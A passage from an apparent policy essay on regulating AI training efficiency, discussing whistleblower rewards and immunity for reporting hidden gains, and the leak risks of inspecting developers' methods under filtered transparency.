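Some evidence suggests that rewards bring people forward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the recovered money, but the industry also differs from others in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole difference. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) studied the law that created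 the securities rewards and estimated that it reduced the probability of fraud by 12 to 22% among the companies it newly affected.

These results don't apply directly to AI, but they suggest how a reward might matter. In the earlier example of 30 people who know about a hidden gain, the yearly chance of at least one report is 45%. If a reward tripled each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 6%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 84%. If every report led to a fine, the fine needed in the base case would fall from about $263 million to $142 million. If only eight people knew, the reward would raise the chance of a report from 15% to 39%, so it is less effective against a company that keeps its methods within a small group.

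A reward of 10 to 30% of a $142 million fine would be $14 million to $43 million, but an employee with valuable shares in the company might lose more if a report made the share price collapse. Sometimes the regulator may be able to measure the gain and lower the cap but not prove that anyone hid it. It should pay for useful information in those cases too, even though there is no fine to share. It would also have to reduce rewards for people who wait, or an employee might let the violation grow to earn a larger reward.

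The people with the best evidence of a hidden gain may have helped to conceal it. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, told American authorities how the Swiss bank helped clients evade taxes. He went to prison for his part in it, then received a $104 million reward in 2012. For a researcher who had used a forbidden training method, the prison sentence might discourage reporting more than the reward would encourage it. Immunity could matter more to such a person than money, especially if only the first person to report could receive it.

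### What does it cost to show the method?

Every inspection of a training method could leak it. To reduce this risk, the draft by Scher and colleagues includes supervised access to the code and data and a record of who looks at them. A leak costs the developer more the longer rivals would have taken to find the method themselves. If half of the $220 million value of a threefold gain comes from a year's lead, an immediate leak costs the developer $110 million, or $55 million if rivals would have caught up in six months. At a 10% risk of a leak, the expected loss is only $5.5 million to $11 million, though a developer with a larger or longer-lasting advantage would lose more.

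A developer that had to publish everything would certainly lose the advantage its secrets give it. Planned Obsolescence supports total transparency in principle but says it would require the most powerful AI companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. AI Futures Project suggests studying "filtered transparency" as an option that might be politically easier. Under this arrangement, research would take place inside a secured site where American and Chinese auditors could see it, and only approved reports, finished models and people could leave.

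Filtered transparency might protect fewer secrets than it seems to, because researchers remember what they learn. The plan very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency and 47% under filtered transparency. The estimate falls to 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside the site with no outside communication, which few scientists would accept. The plan acknowledges that these estimates don't come from security experts. But if nearly half of the methods would leak anyway, publishing the rest adds less danger than a comparison with perfect secrecy would suggest.

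The danger also depends on how much hidden compute exists. A threefold gain lets a secret project with 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP match a model that previously needed 10^24 FLOP. If the governments have found almost all the chips, the project may still be far behind legal developers, and the regulator gains more from measuring efficiency accurately than it loses through the leak. If many chips are missing, the leak could be worse than an inaccurate cap, because lowering the cap limits only the developers that obey it.

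For a ratcheting cap, though, the regulator mainly needs to know the size of the gain. An inspector could compare the developer's method with a standard recipe inside the developer's own data centre and send out only the result. The regulator could then set the cap without receiving the code. Other inspectors would need to repeat some of the tests, since a dishonest or careless inspector could report the wrong number. Each repetition would show the method to more people, but far fewer than if the developer had to publish it.
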